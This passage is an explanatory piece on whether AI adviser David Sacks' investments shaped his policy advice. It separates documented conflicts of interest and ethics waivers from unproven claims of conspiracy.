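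Sacks' job was to advise the president, so he had access and probably influence, though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also lobbied Trump directly. To show that Sacks' investments shaped his advice, an investigator would need evidence that his positions changed when his holdings did, or messages in which he weighed one against the other. Many technology investors held the same views on regulation before any of them entered government. They also lose sometimes. Many of them wanted a ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it in July 2025.

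There is evidence that both groups advocated openly and had considerable access, but not that either had a secret plan. The ties still matter, even if nobody can prove that they changed a decision. US law bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they have an exemption or a waiver, and Sacks received waivers for some of his holdings. Like the ban on shared directors, this rule applies to the tie itself because private motives are hard to prove. A documented conflict of interest is enough to justify disclosure, or asking someone to step aside from a decision, but an accusation of conspiracy needs evidence of what people agreed to do.
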